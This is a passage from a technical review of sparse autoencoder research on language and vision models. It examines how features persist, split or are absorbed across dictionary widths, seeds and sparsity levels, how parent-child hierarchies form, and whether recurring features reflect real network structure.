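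A feature can split and still have a match at 0.7. If a feature for San Francisco split into eleven features for parts of the city, and one of them had a cosine of 0.75 with the original, the original would count as persistent. Activations provide a stricter test. Suppose a specific feature fires on a share $q$ of a broad feature's inputs, at the same strength, and nowhere else. For features that fire rarely, the correlation between the two is about $\sqrt{q}$. An even split into two would give a correlation of 0.71, just above a threshold of 0.7, while an even split into three would give only 0.58. When Peng and colleagues required an activation correlation of at least 0.7 instead of a cosine of 0.7, 59.7% of the 4,096 Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features persisted. Most of the persistent directions therefore can't be fragments of a feature that has split evenly into many.

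The wider dictionaries also had about as many broad features as the narrower ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. By contrast, k-means clusters of the same embeddings became smaller throughout as their number increased.

More prevalent features were more likely to persist. At widths from 16,384 to 65,536, prevalence alone predicted persistence with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 for Gemini and 0.82 to 0.92 for Nemotron. Lim and colleagues had found that activation frequency was a much weaker predictor of which features return under another seed, with an AUROC of 0.61. The results may differ partly because Peng and colleagues count a feature as present only when its activation exceeds the median of all positive activations in the SAE, so their prevalence measure also reflects activation strength.

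### Comparing a new width with a new seed

Two SAEs of different widths also start from different random weights, so some of their disagreement would occur even if their widths were the same. To estimate how much, Peng and colleagues trained a second Gemini SAE at each of three widths.

| Width | Features with a match in the second SAE of the same width | Features with a match in every wider SAE | The same for the second SAE's features |
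|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 48.8% |

In the 32,768-feature dictionary, 45.5% of features have no partner in a dictionary of the same width trained with a new seed. Changing the seed alone produces nearly as much mismatch as the two wider dictionaries do. In the 512-feature dictionary, only 8.2% of features lack a partner under a new seed, so most of the mismatch with wider dictionaries must have another cause.

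The gap between the first two columns of percentages reflects more than width, because the first column requires one match and the second requires five. At 4,096 features, the gap is 14.4 percentage points. If every feature had the same independent 87% chance of matching in each comparison, only 50% would match all five times, fewer than the 72.6% observed. Persistence therefore depends on a core of features that recur across SAEs, like the highly stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' seed study. A fair control would count how many features match in five further SAEs of the same width. Larger dictionaries also bias the comparison in the other direction, because one with 131,072 features offers 32 times as many candidates as one with 4,096.

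The table also doesn't show whether the same features survive both changes. At 4,096 features, 87.0% survive one change and 72.6% survive the other, so at least 59.6% must survive both. At 32,768, the guaranteed minimum is only 3%. A large overlap is more plausible, since common features tend to do well in both tests, but confirming it would require counting the features that survive both. The near-identical rates in the last column show that the persistence rate is reproducible across the two seeds, but not that the same features persist in each.

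### Sparsity changed along with width

Peng and colleagues also increased the number of active features with width, from 32 in the four narrowest SAEs to 64 in the next three and 128 in the two widest. Their theory requires a sparsity level that suits the network, and they regard using more active features in larger dictionaries as conventional. Because sparsity then varies along with width, they also retrained three of the narrower SAEs for each model with 128 active features.

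| Model and width | Original active features | Match between original and 128 active, same width | Persistent, original | Persistent, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, 512 | 32 | 76.0% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini, 4,096 | 32 | 72.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini, 32,768 | 64 | 50.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron, 512 | 32 | 80.1% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron, 4,096 | 32 | 80.2% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
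| Nemotron, 32,768 | 64 | 55.5% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence remained substantial but fell in five of the six cases. The comparison does not hold sparsity fixed for the two smaller widths, because the wider SAEs kept their original settings. For example, the retrained SAE of 4,096 features was still matched against three SAEs with 64 active features. All the dictionaries have 128 active features only at a width of 32,768. About 40% of features persisted at that width in both models, which shows that persistence doesn't require raising the sparsity level with the width.

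In the same-width column for Gemini at 4,096 features, changing only the seed left 87.0% of features with a match. With 128 active features instead of 32, the figure was 72.0%, almost the same as the share that persisted in all five wider dictionaries. The change in sparsity could therefore explain a good part of the loss that might be attributed to width.

The number of active features may also have affected Leask and colleagues' results. Their GPT-2 SAEs averaged about 40 at every width from 1,536 upwards. Peng and colleagues argue that having too few active features makes an SAE more likely to combine concepts, and they suspect this happened in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues cite work concluding that many commonly used SAEs have too few. If so, the composed features in GPT-2 may result from keeping the number of active features low while the width grew 64-fold.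 Repeating the meta-SAE experiment with more active features in the wider dictionaries would test this.

It is also unclear how far persistence in embedding models applies to the residual stream, which Peng and colleagues name as a next step. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas the residual stream has a separate vector for each token and contains details such as word fragments. Many of GPT-2's unstable features respond to such details. But features are not clearly more stable in embedding models. The 54.5% agreement between seeds at 32,768 features is below the 75% average that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2 at half that width.

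Both studies find that wide dictionaries contain features that narrow ones lack. Persistence measures how much of the narrow dictionary also appears in the wide one, while stitching measures how much of the wide dictionary is new, so both can be large at the same time. The studies disagree about whether the features of a wide dictionary are basic units or combinations.

### Decomposition in both directions

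Peng and colleagues treat the features of the 131,072-feature Gemini SAE as approximate atoms and write the feature directions of narrower SAEs as sums of them. For example, one feature of the 4,096-feature SAE responds to "transform", the Transformers film franchise and electrical transformers. Its direction is a mixture of features from the larger SAE that respond to these more selectively. They call such a mixture a molecule, and expect it to split into separate features when the dictionary is large enough and enough features can be active at once.

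So one study builds wide features from narrow ones and concludes that the wide ones are compound, while the other builds narrow features from wide ones and concludes that the narrow ones are compound. Both constructions can work for the same features. In the colour example, "blue square" is the sum of "blue" and "square". If the three shape directions are 120° apart in a plane, they sum to zero, so "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" add up to three times "blue". Each set is a sparse combination of the other, so decoder directions alone cannot determine which is more basic. Activations could, for example by showing whether the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently.

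Peng and colleagues also apply the molecule account to neighbourhoods, suggesting that the features around the Golden Gate Bridge lie close together because they share a San Francisco component. In a dictionary with enough capacity, that component would become a separate feature and the others would move apart. As an example, they found that the median cosine between Gemini features for words that begin with "a" was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The number of active features also doubled between the two SAEs, so either change could explain the drop.

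If the pattern is general, a tight neighbourhood of features might recur with every seed at one width and disappear at a larger one, even though the larger dictionary still has features for all the same concepts. Lim and colleagues found that crowded features recur more often, but they compared seeds at a single width, so their finding does not conflict with this.

### The Golden Retriever feature under three methods

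Whether a feature splits can depend on the training method, even when the network, dictionary sizes and approximate sparsity are the same. *Beyond SAEs* compares dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 features for the vision model CLIP, with about 32 and 128 active features respectively. Each smaller dictionary has a feature for golden retrievers. In ReLU and TopK SAEs, the larger dictionary contains almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. With the encoder-free method ConSDL, the feature corresponds to six features in the larger dictionary, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.75, which respond to details such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies.

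This example was selected, but it fits a trend across all four models tested. Features learned consistently in the narrow dictionary were more likely to have several counterparts in the wide one with ConSDL than with ReLU or TopK SAEs. In Pythia-160M, for instance, a feature for plants split under ConSDL into features for species, cultivation and flowers, while a ReLU SAE kept a single close match.

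The number of active features rose fourfold in all three methods, so having too few cannot explain the difference between them. The result also shows that stability across seeds does not guarantee persistence across widths, since ConSDL had the highest agreement between seeds but was the only method to split the retriever feature. At least in this example, the new features were useful distinctions rather than random fragments, so a low persistence rate does not always indicate a poor dictionary.

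The six directions also show what can survive a split. Their cosines with one another are about 0.5. If each has a cosine of 0.7 with the original and they have nothing else in common, the expected value is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. They therefore seem to share little besides the original direction. The average of $n$ directions that have a cosine $c$ with the original and $\rho$ with one another has a cosine with the original of

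$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)\rho}} .$$

If six features in the wider dictionary have an average cosine similarity of $c = 0.7$ with the narrow dictionary's single golden retriever feature, and an average of $\rho = 0.5$ with each other, their mean direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with that feature. Matching them individually at a threshold of 0.7 would accept some of the six and reject others.

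## Parent and child features

The six features that replaced the golden retriever feature can be called its children because they all point partly in its direction. Researchers use "parent" and "child" for at least three relations between features, and two features can have one of these relations without the others. The distinction matters for stability because features can fire on the same inputs in every run while the angles between them change.

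### Three meanings of hierarchy

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) define hierarchy by activations, so that one feature is the child of another if it fires only on inputs where the other also fires. Below, "containment" refers to this relation. Another definition uses directions, and counts a feature as a child if its decoder direction has a clearly positive cosine with the parent's. A third definition comes from feature splitting and links two dictionaries, so that a feature of a narrow SAE is the parent of the features that replace it in a wider one.

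Containment can pair unrelated features. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, describe a feature in one of their GPT-2 SAEs that fires mainly on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". It also fires weakly wherever another feature responds to words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so by containment the political feature counts as its child. Features that fire very often cause similar errors. One feature with no discernible meaning was active on 20% of tokens, including every token on which many narrower features fired.

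SAEs can also mix one feature's direction into another's when the features have no hierarchy. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data with five known features. On average, two features were active at a time, but the SAEs were allowed only 1.8 active latents. When the first feature tended to occur with the other four, the learned directions for those four each contained some of the first feature's direction. They contained a negative amount of it when the first feature tended to be absent when they were present, and none when there was no correlation.

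When a feature splits, the parent and its children may not appear together in either dictionary. For example, a narrow SAE might have one feature for pets, while a wide SAE has features for cats and dogs but none for pets.

### Angles that change while firing patterns stay the same

Suppose a parent and its child have decoder directions $e_p$ and $e_c$ and activations $z_p$ and $z_c$. Together they contribute $z_p e_p + z_c e_c$ to the reconstruction. Adding $\lambda z_c e_p$ to this sum and subtracting it again gives

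$$z_p e_p + z_c e_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,e_p + z_c\,(e_c - \lambda e_p)$$

for any number $\lambda$. The right-hand side describes a different pair of features with the same total contribution. The parent keeps its direction but fires more strongly when the child is active, and the child's direction loses $\lambda$ times the parent's.

Peng and colleagues point out that if $\lambda$ is zero or positive, both new features fire on exactly the same inputs as the old ones. The parent's new activation is positive only where its old one was, because the child never fires without the parent. If the child sometimes fired alone, the new parent would also fire on those inputs, so this freedom in choosing $\lambda$ is specific to hierarchies.

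If $e_p$ and $e_c$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the child's new direction has length $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$ and a cosine of $-\lambda/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$ with the parent. The last column below assumes two children of the same parent that start out perpendicular to each other and both have the same multiple of $e_p$ subtracted.

| $\lambda$ | Child with parent | New child with old child | Child with sibling |
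|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.89 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Every row has the same reconstruction and the same number of active features, so a TopK SAE's loss is the same for all of them. Two runs could therefore learn the same family with quite different cosines between its members. If one run had $\lambda = 0$ and the other $\lambda = 2$, the child would not match at the 0.7 threshold, even though its activations in the two runs correlated perfectly.

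Firing patterns did persist better than directions when Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 1,024 families, each with one parent and two children. They counted a feature as persistent if it had a match of at least 0.8 in every wider SAE. By activation correlation, 92% to 99% of features persisted, depending on the width, while the share by decoder cosine rose from 61.5% at a width of 128 to 91.8% at 2,048. The identity may explain only part of this gap, because small dictionaries also merge related features, which changes their directions. When the SAEs had far too few active features, the persistence of firing patterns fell most, so persistent directions don't guarantee persistent firing patterns either.

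An L1 penalty removes the freedom in $\lambda$ because it grows with the sum of the activations. On an input where parent and child both have strength 1, the sum is 2 at $\lambda = 0$ and 3.41 at $\lambda = 1$. The sum falls as $\lambda$ decreases, including below $\lambda = 0$.

### Absorption

At $\lambda = -1$, the child's direction becomes $e_c + e_p$ and the parent's activation becomes $z_p - z_c$. If the two strengths are equal, the parent's activation is zero whenever the child fires, and the child's feature supplies both directions. Chanin and colleagues named this *feature absorption*. It uses one fewer active feature on every such input, so it also helps a TopK SAE whose limit on active features is too low.

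The exchange is exact only if the child is never stronger than the parent, because activations cannot be negative. When the parent is stronger, it still fires at reduced strength to make up the difference. Full absorption without loss of accuracy therefore requires the two strengths to rise and fall together.

Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a small experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, all with strength 1. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with an L1 penalty recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, without changing its frequency. The SAE's feature for the common concept kept the right direction but no longer fired when the rarer one was present. Its feature for the rarer concept now pointed along the sum of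 the two original directions. This reduced the average number of active SAE features needed for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 per input.

In a language model, absorption leaves gaps in a feature's firing that are hard to predict from its description. One Gemma Scope SAE has a feature that fires on tokens starting with S, but not on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that best identifies an initial S. This is little more than the roughly 0.09 expected for the best of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so a search for child features by cosine could easily have missed it. But the feature fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the general S feature would, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, while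 removing all of it except its S component had no significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. The rate rose with dictionary width and sparsity. Their measure probably underestimates the rate, because it counts only cases where none of the main features activate and a single other feature takes their place.

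All Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so these results don't show whether another run would leave the same gaps. The usual matching tests would hardly detect a difference. If the S feature missed a random tenth of its tokens in each of two runs, its activations in the two runs would still correlate at about 0.9, and its decoder direction could stay the same.

### Why an L1 penalty destabilises hierarchies

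*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that no optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty contains a feature that fires only when another does, unless their directions coincide. A short calculation gives the reason. Suppose the directions have a cosine of $\cos\theta$, and training moves a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the parent's direction into the child's. On inputs where the child is active, the parent's activation can fall by $\varepsilon z_c$. The child's new direction is slightly longer than one, and scaling it back raises the child's activation by about $\varepsilon z_c \cos\theta$. The penalty therefore falls in proportion to

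$$\varepsilon z_c\,(1 - \cos\theta),$$

while the reconstruction stays the same. Unless the cosine is 1, there is always some further gain from moving towards absorption.

The theory's general condition compares angles with activation ranges. For a pair, it requires

$$-\cos\theta \in \text{range of}\; \Big(\frac{z_c}{\bar z_c} - 1\Big) \;\text{on inputs where } z_p = 0,$$

where $\bar z_c$ is the child's mean activation over all inputs, and the range includes everything between the smallest and largest values. If the features are independent, the child is sometimes strongly active while the parent is off, and the range is usually wide enough for any angle. In a strict hierarchy, the child is always off when the parent is off. The range shrinks to the single value −1, which forces the cosine to be 1.

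Splitting and absorption both avoid the problem by making the features mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces "dog" with one feature per breed. Absorption keeps a "dog" feature, but in effect it means "a dog that isn't one of the breeds with their own feature".

The paper tested the condition on an L1-penalized SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. Among about 3,700 sufficiently active features, no pair violated it on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and most were hierarchical. For instance, a feature for French loan words fired so widely on French text that it was active on every input that activated a grammatical feature.

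The absence of violations on the training data is weaker evidence than it seems. A single input where the child fires strongly without the parent is enough to widen the range, so a pair with 99% containment would normally pass. The condition also applies to an ideal dictionary with no encoder, and it is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

### One, two or three features for pets

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion because their theory has no L1 penalty and instead allows a fixed number of active features. In their example, pet, cat and dog are three perpendicular directions of length one. Half of the inputs are pet + cat and half are pet + dog, so each input has a squared length of 2.

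| Features available | Directions, before scaling to length one | Active per input | Feature that fires on all pets | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | 1 | yes | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | 1 | none | 0 |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | 2 | yes | 0 |

With one feature, the SAE reconstructs every animal as a pet that is half cat and half dog. With two, it reconstructs cats and dogs exactly but loses the general pet feature. With three, the pet feature can return. Peng and colleagues call the loss at two features "mesoscale feature splitting".

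The loss would not show up in decoder cosines. The single feature in the first row has a cosine of 0.87 with both features in the second row and 0.82 with the pet feature in the third row. By the usual threshold, it counts as persisting across all the rows, even though no feature in the second dictionary fires on all pets.

In this simple version, the third feature doesn't improve the reconstruction, because two features already make it perfect. It helps when the strengths vary. If the strengths of "pet" and "cat" are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cat inputs fill a square, and the best single direction misses one eighth of their average squared length. Separate features for "pet" and "cat" remove this error, but only if the SAE can activate both at once. The parent can therefore be missing because the dictionary is too narrow or because too few features can be active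 at once.

The hierarchical recovery theorem generalises the example to many families, each with one parent and two children. A family is active on some share $p_i$ of inputs, and when it is active, so are its parent and exactly one child. Both children must occur reasonably often whichever other families are present, and the strengths must vary freely. Let $T(n)$ be the total share for all families outside the $n$ most common. A sufficiently accurate dictionary of width $m$, with the right number of active features, then recovers the firing patterns of all three members of every family with

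$$p_i \ge C\,T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor).$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the width, as in the recovery principle for features without a hierarchy. The theorem guarantees the firing patterns but not the directions, which the identity above doesn't determine. However, its proof fixes the line along which the parent's direction lies and the plane that parent and child span. Under these assumptions, a second run should return the parent's direction and this plane, but could give the child a different direction within that plane.

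Both versions of the example have one animal per input. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider inputs with $k$ children active at once. Each child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular part of length $a$, and every active feature costs $s$. Separate child features cost $ks$ and leave no error. A single parent feature costs $s$ and leaves an error of $a^2 k$, so it is cheaper if

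$$s > \frac{a^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The parent feature never wins when one child is active, but it wins when two are active if $s$ exceeds $2a^2$. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but it is the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe, since the parent feature replaces the children. TopK SAEs trained on such data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept a parent feature alongside features for the children's own parts.

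### A letter feature that disappears and returns

Peng and colleagues looked for lost and returning parents in their SAEs on embedding models. They labelled 200,000 English words by first letter and by first two letters. For each label, they chose the feature and activation threshold that identified it best on half of the words, then tested them on the other half. The table shows how often the feature for initial "a" fired on four groups of words in the Gemini SAEs.

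| Width | Words in "ah" | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At a width of 2,048, narrower features had taken over three of the groups. They fired on 87% of the "ab" words, 89% of the "ap" words and 78% of the "as" words. The largest SAE had both the general feature and features for the four groups.

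The general feature's direction hardly changed in the middle. In terms of the largest SAE's directions, it was 0.92 times the "a" direction plus a small amount of "ah", and the "ab" feature was 0.85 times the "ab" direction plus 0.36 times the "a" direction. Peng and colleagues describe this as splitting, but it also fits absorption closely, because the parent keeps nearly the same direction but stops firing on many of the children's inputs, and the children's directions contain part of the parent's.

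The feature was no longer lost and then recovered when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs 128 active features, the same number as the largest. They conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. They retrained SAEs with widths of 512, 4,096 and 32,768, but not the width of 2,048 shown in the table. The result is still strong evidence that widening the dictionary does not inevitably lose the feature.

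### Parent-child pairs at the largest width

To find hierarchies without labels, Peng and colleagues searched the 131,072-feature Gemini SAE for containment, using about 90 million texts. They counted a feature as active only above a small threshold. A pair qualified if:

- the parent was active on at least 70% of the child's inputs, with an allowance for sampling error;
- the child was active on at most half of the parent's inputs;
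- the parent was at least five times as common among the child's inputs as among all inputs.

They also required both features to be active together on at least 100 inputs, which gave 154,316 pairs. They then removed shortcuts, such as a link from "food" to "cheddar" when "cheese" lies between them, which left 114,762 pairs. Some chains have several steps, such as "music" to "jazz" to "John Coltrane".

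These rules reduce the two kinds of false parent that Cao and colleagues describe. The activation threshold excludes very weak firing, and the last rule excludes any parent active on more than a fifth of all inputs. But the rules still allow a parent to be inactive on up to about 30% of a child's inputs, so the count doesn't show that the SAE is free of absorption.

The return of the general "a" feature may also explain why the median cosine among the "a"-prefix features fell from 0.144 to 0.008 in the largest SAE. If each of these features had a cosine of 0.38 with a common "a" direction and they shared nothing else, their cosines with one another would be about 0.144, so losing that direction would account for the fall. Some clusters of related features may therefore result from limited width or too few active features.

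If the children had each lost the same multiple $\lambda$ of the parent's direction, a sibling cosine of 0.008 would correspond to a $\lambda$ of only about 0.09. The training loss allows a choice of $\lambda$, and therefore a wide range of angles, but training seems to have ended near the perpendicular arrangement in this family. A second seed would show whether it usually does.

### SAEs that impose a hierarchy

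Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own. If the parent is in the first part and the child is not, this reconstruction cannot use the child in place of the parent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on synthetic hierarchies. In an ordinary SAE, the parent stopped firing when its children fired, and parent and child directions were very similar. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent stayed active and the learned directions matched the true ones.

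The extra requirement also settles the value of $\lambda$. With perpendicular directions, the first part of the dictionary has to approximate $z_p e_p + z_c e_c$ by $(z_p + \lambda z_c)\,e_p$, with a squared error of

$$z_c^2\,(1 + \lambda^2).$$

This is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, so the requirement discourages both absorption and the rearrangements that leave firing unchanged. The angle between a parent and its child should therefore be more reproducible in Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK SAEs. That doesn't make the whole dictionary reproducible, since among the seven methods compared on CLIP, Matryoshka SAEs had the poorest matches between seeds.

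Cao and colleagues build a tree of features into the SAE. A feature in a later layer of the dictionary can be assigned a parent in an earlier one, and the SAE sets the child's activation to zero whenever the parent is inactive. Each group of layers that starts with the first must also reconstruct the input, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, the method periodically takes children that have stopped firing and assigns them to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

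Containment holds by construction in such a tree, so finding it again under another seed would not be evidence about the network. Only the choice of parent for each child could be informative. That choice depends partly on which features stop firing during training, and those features may well vary between seeds.

Cao and colleagues test whether an assigned parent and child are also related in meaning. They train a linear classifier to detect when the child fires, then check whether the decoder directions of both parent and child are among the five closest to the classifier's direction. On GPT-2, Tree SAEs passed this test more often than TopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAEs, but they also had more features that never fired.

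The test result depends on $\lambda$. In the pet example, suppose the classifier for dogs uses the direction pet + dog, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the pet and dog directions. At $\lambda = 1$, the dog feature's direction becomes dog − pet, which is perpendicular to pet + dog. The pair would then fail the test, although both features fire on the same inputs as before and reconstruct them equally well.

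### Comparing whole trees across seeds

None of these studies compares whole trees from different seeds. Peng and colleagues used their second seeds only to match single directions, and extracted their hierarchy from one SAE. Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in individual SAEs, and Cao and colleagues compared types of SAE.

A comparison of two runs could start by matching features by their activations, since decoder cosines may change with $\lambda$. If it uses directions, it should first remove the parent's component from each child, as Peng and colleagues do when they check the directions learned from synthetic families. It would then extract parent-child pairs from both runs with the same rules and count how many recur.

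Counting all ancestor pairs would be better than counting only direct parent-child links. If one run has features for food, cheese and cheddar, and a second run has no cheese feature, cheddar becomes a direct child of food. Counting only direct links would show two lost links and one new one, even though food is still an ancestor of cheddar.

The share of parent-child pairs expected to return by chance again depends on how many single features return. The Gemini SAEs with 32,768 features had a match rate of 54.5%, so about 30% of pairs would keep both members if features returned independently. If both members return with the same firing patterns, the containment between them returns automatically. A tree would show stability beyond that of its single features only if parents and children returned together more often than equally common unrelated features, or if a child without its original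 parent regularly came under another feature that covered the same inputs.

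## Whether recurring structure is structure of the network

Even if the same trees of features came back under every seed, it would not follow that the network contains them. The step from recurrence to the network rests on three claims:

1. Structure that recurs across runs does not come from the seed.
2. Structure that does not come from the seed comes from the activations.
3. Structure in the activations is structure that the network uses.

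If runs start from independent random weights and agree more than expected by chance, the starting weights cannot explain the agreement. This is the safest claim about recurring structure, but it fails when runs share their starting weights and is weaker when they share a data order.

The other two claims need more evidence. Runs also share an architecture and a loss, which could explain why their results agree, and later layers may ignore some of what the activations contain.

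### What agreement implies if errors are independent

Suppose the activations contain a true direction $t$, and each of two runs learns it imperfectly, with a cosine of $c$. The learned directions are then

$$e = c\,t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u, \qquad e' = c\,t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u',$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the directions of the two errors, both perpendicular to $t$. The cosine between the runs is

$$e \cdot e' = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,(u \cdot u').$$

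If the errors are unrelated, $u \cdot u'$ is close to zero and the runs agree at about $c^2$. An agreement of 0.8 then implies that each run has a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction $t$. If the errors have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the same agreement implies a cosine of only 0.77 with $t$. If the errors have a cosine of 0.8, the runs would agree at 0.8 even if neither had learned anything about $t$. Agreement is therefore good evidence that the runs have found $t$ only to the extent that their errors differ.

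Experiments with known directions mostly support the view that features recurring across seeds reflect real structure. *Beyond SAEs* generated data from 3,072 to 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time, and varied how unequal their frequencies were. It trained seven methods from three seeds in each of 16 settings. Across all methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true directions at 0.90. For the activations of matched features, the correlation was 0.99.

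Much of that correlation reflects how hard the settings were. With equal frequencies, TopK SAEs matched the true directions at 0.98 when there were about 3,000 directions, but at 0.18 when there were about 12,000, barely above chance (roughly 0.16). Any measure that is high in easy settings and low in impossible ones will correlate with recovery. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the more consistent of two methods in the same setting is closer to the truth. *Beyond SAEs* also cautions that agreement does not establish recovery.

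Song and colleagues also found that agreement was lower than recovery when an SAE was far too small. With 80 features for 800 true directions, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60, close to the 0.56 expected if errors were independent. They describe agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. If that held generally, high agreement would imply high recovery.

### Runs that share their errors

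Recurring structure is not always structure of the network. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) drew 100 random directions in 80 dimensions and made some much more common than others. Each data point combined five directions. They trained ten SAEs of each type and compared them with one another and with the true directions.

| SAE type | Agreement between seeds | Agreement with the true directions |
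|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-$k$ | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

For the first three types, runs agree with each other more closely than with the truth. If their errors were independent, two runs that each had a cosine of $c$ with the truth would have a cosine of about $c^2$ with each other, which is never larger than $c$ for a cosine between 0 and 1. These runs must therefore be making some of the same mistakes. Runs of the ordinary SAE also agree with each other more than runs of either Matryoshka version do, though one Matryoshka version recovers the truth slightly better. Runs of the ordered SAE have a cosine of 0.81 with the truth and 0.66 with each other, which is almost exactly what independent errors would produce.

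Wang and colleagues don't analyse the shared mistakes, but *Sparse but Wrong* shows how they can arise. Its SAEs with too few active features mixed correlated directions, and the correlations in the data are the same for every seed. Two such runs could match very well while both were wrong, and the cosines between features would be wrong in the same way in both. A recurring neighbourhood may therefore consist of separate concepts that the training objective has pulled together.

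Duplicate features can also raise agreement. ConSDL, the encoder-free method of *Beyond SAEs*, selects features with an L1 penalty and then refits their strengths without it, because the penalty makes them too small. ConSDL also penalises similar directions among features that are active together. The study removed these parts in turn for CLIP dictionaries of 12,288 features.

| Version | Agreement between seeds | Duplicated features |
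|---|---|---|
| Optimisation only | 0.84 | 9,270 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 5,564 |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.70 | 56 |
| With both | 0.78 | 1 |

The version with 5,564 duplicates scores highest on agreement because copies of well-matched features raise the average. For example, if half the features in a dictionary of 100 return at a cosine of 0.9 and half at 0.4, the average is 0.65. If 40 of the poorly matched features became copies of a well-matched one, the average would rise to 0.85, but the dictionary would represent fewer concepts. Duplicates also distort the geometry by creating tight clusters that recur with every seed.

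### Training SAEs on a random network

If the SAE's biases alone could make runs agree, runs should agree on any activations. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, keeping the architecture and SAE settings the same as for the trained network. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, a large share of features from the trained network were stable. That share was much smaller in the random network, where most features were unstable.

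Automatic descriptions did not reveal the difference, because many features of the random network received descriptions that predicted well where those features fired. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, had already found this for Pythia models of many sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, description scores and reconstruction quality were both similar for trained and random networks.

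In the trained GPT-2, perfect description scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones, so the scores are of some use. But a good description does not show that a feature reflects anything the network learned, and recurrence was the better test of that here.

It is less clear why recurrence collapses. A random transformer still gives each token its own random vector, so its activations are highly structured, with a direction for nearly every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs have only 16,384 features, so SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different subsets of these directions, as with Song and colleagues' undersized SAEs. A trained network's activations may also be spread much more unevenly than a random network's, and an uneven spread can raise agreement by itself. The Gaussian control in Li's output test rules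 out this explanation for single features in two vision settings, but nobody appears to have repeated it on GPT-2.

The control also covers only single features. Some larger structures would probably recur even in a random network. Features that fire on code would still fire together because code and prose occur separately in the documents, and a feature for words starting with "ab" would still fire only where a feature for words starting with "a" does. These clusters and hierarchies are present in the activations, but they come from the text. Before attributing a cluster or hierarchy to training, researchers would need to apply the same extraction to a random network and compare the results.

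### Benchmarks that nearly random directions pass

The last claim, that the network uses what its activations contain, needs evidence from interventions. That evidence is stronger for stable features. Removing them damaged GPT-2's predictions more than removing unstable ones did, and many matched pairs in Li's vision experiments had nearly the same effect on the output. However, directions that an SAE has barely learned can also perform well in some intervention tests.

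*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests three restricted SAEs against ordinary ones. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A soft-frozen decoder can move each direction, but its cosine with the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. The table compares them with a fully trained BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 73,728 features, 160 of them active per token.

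| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

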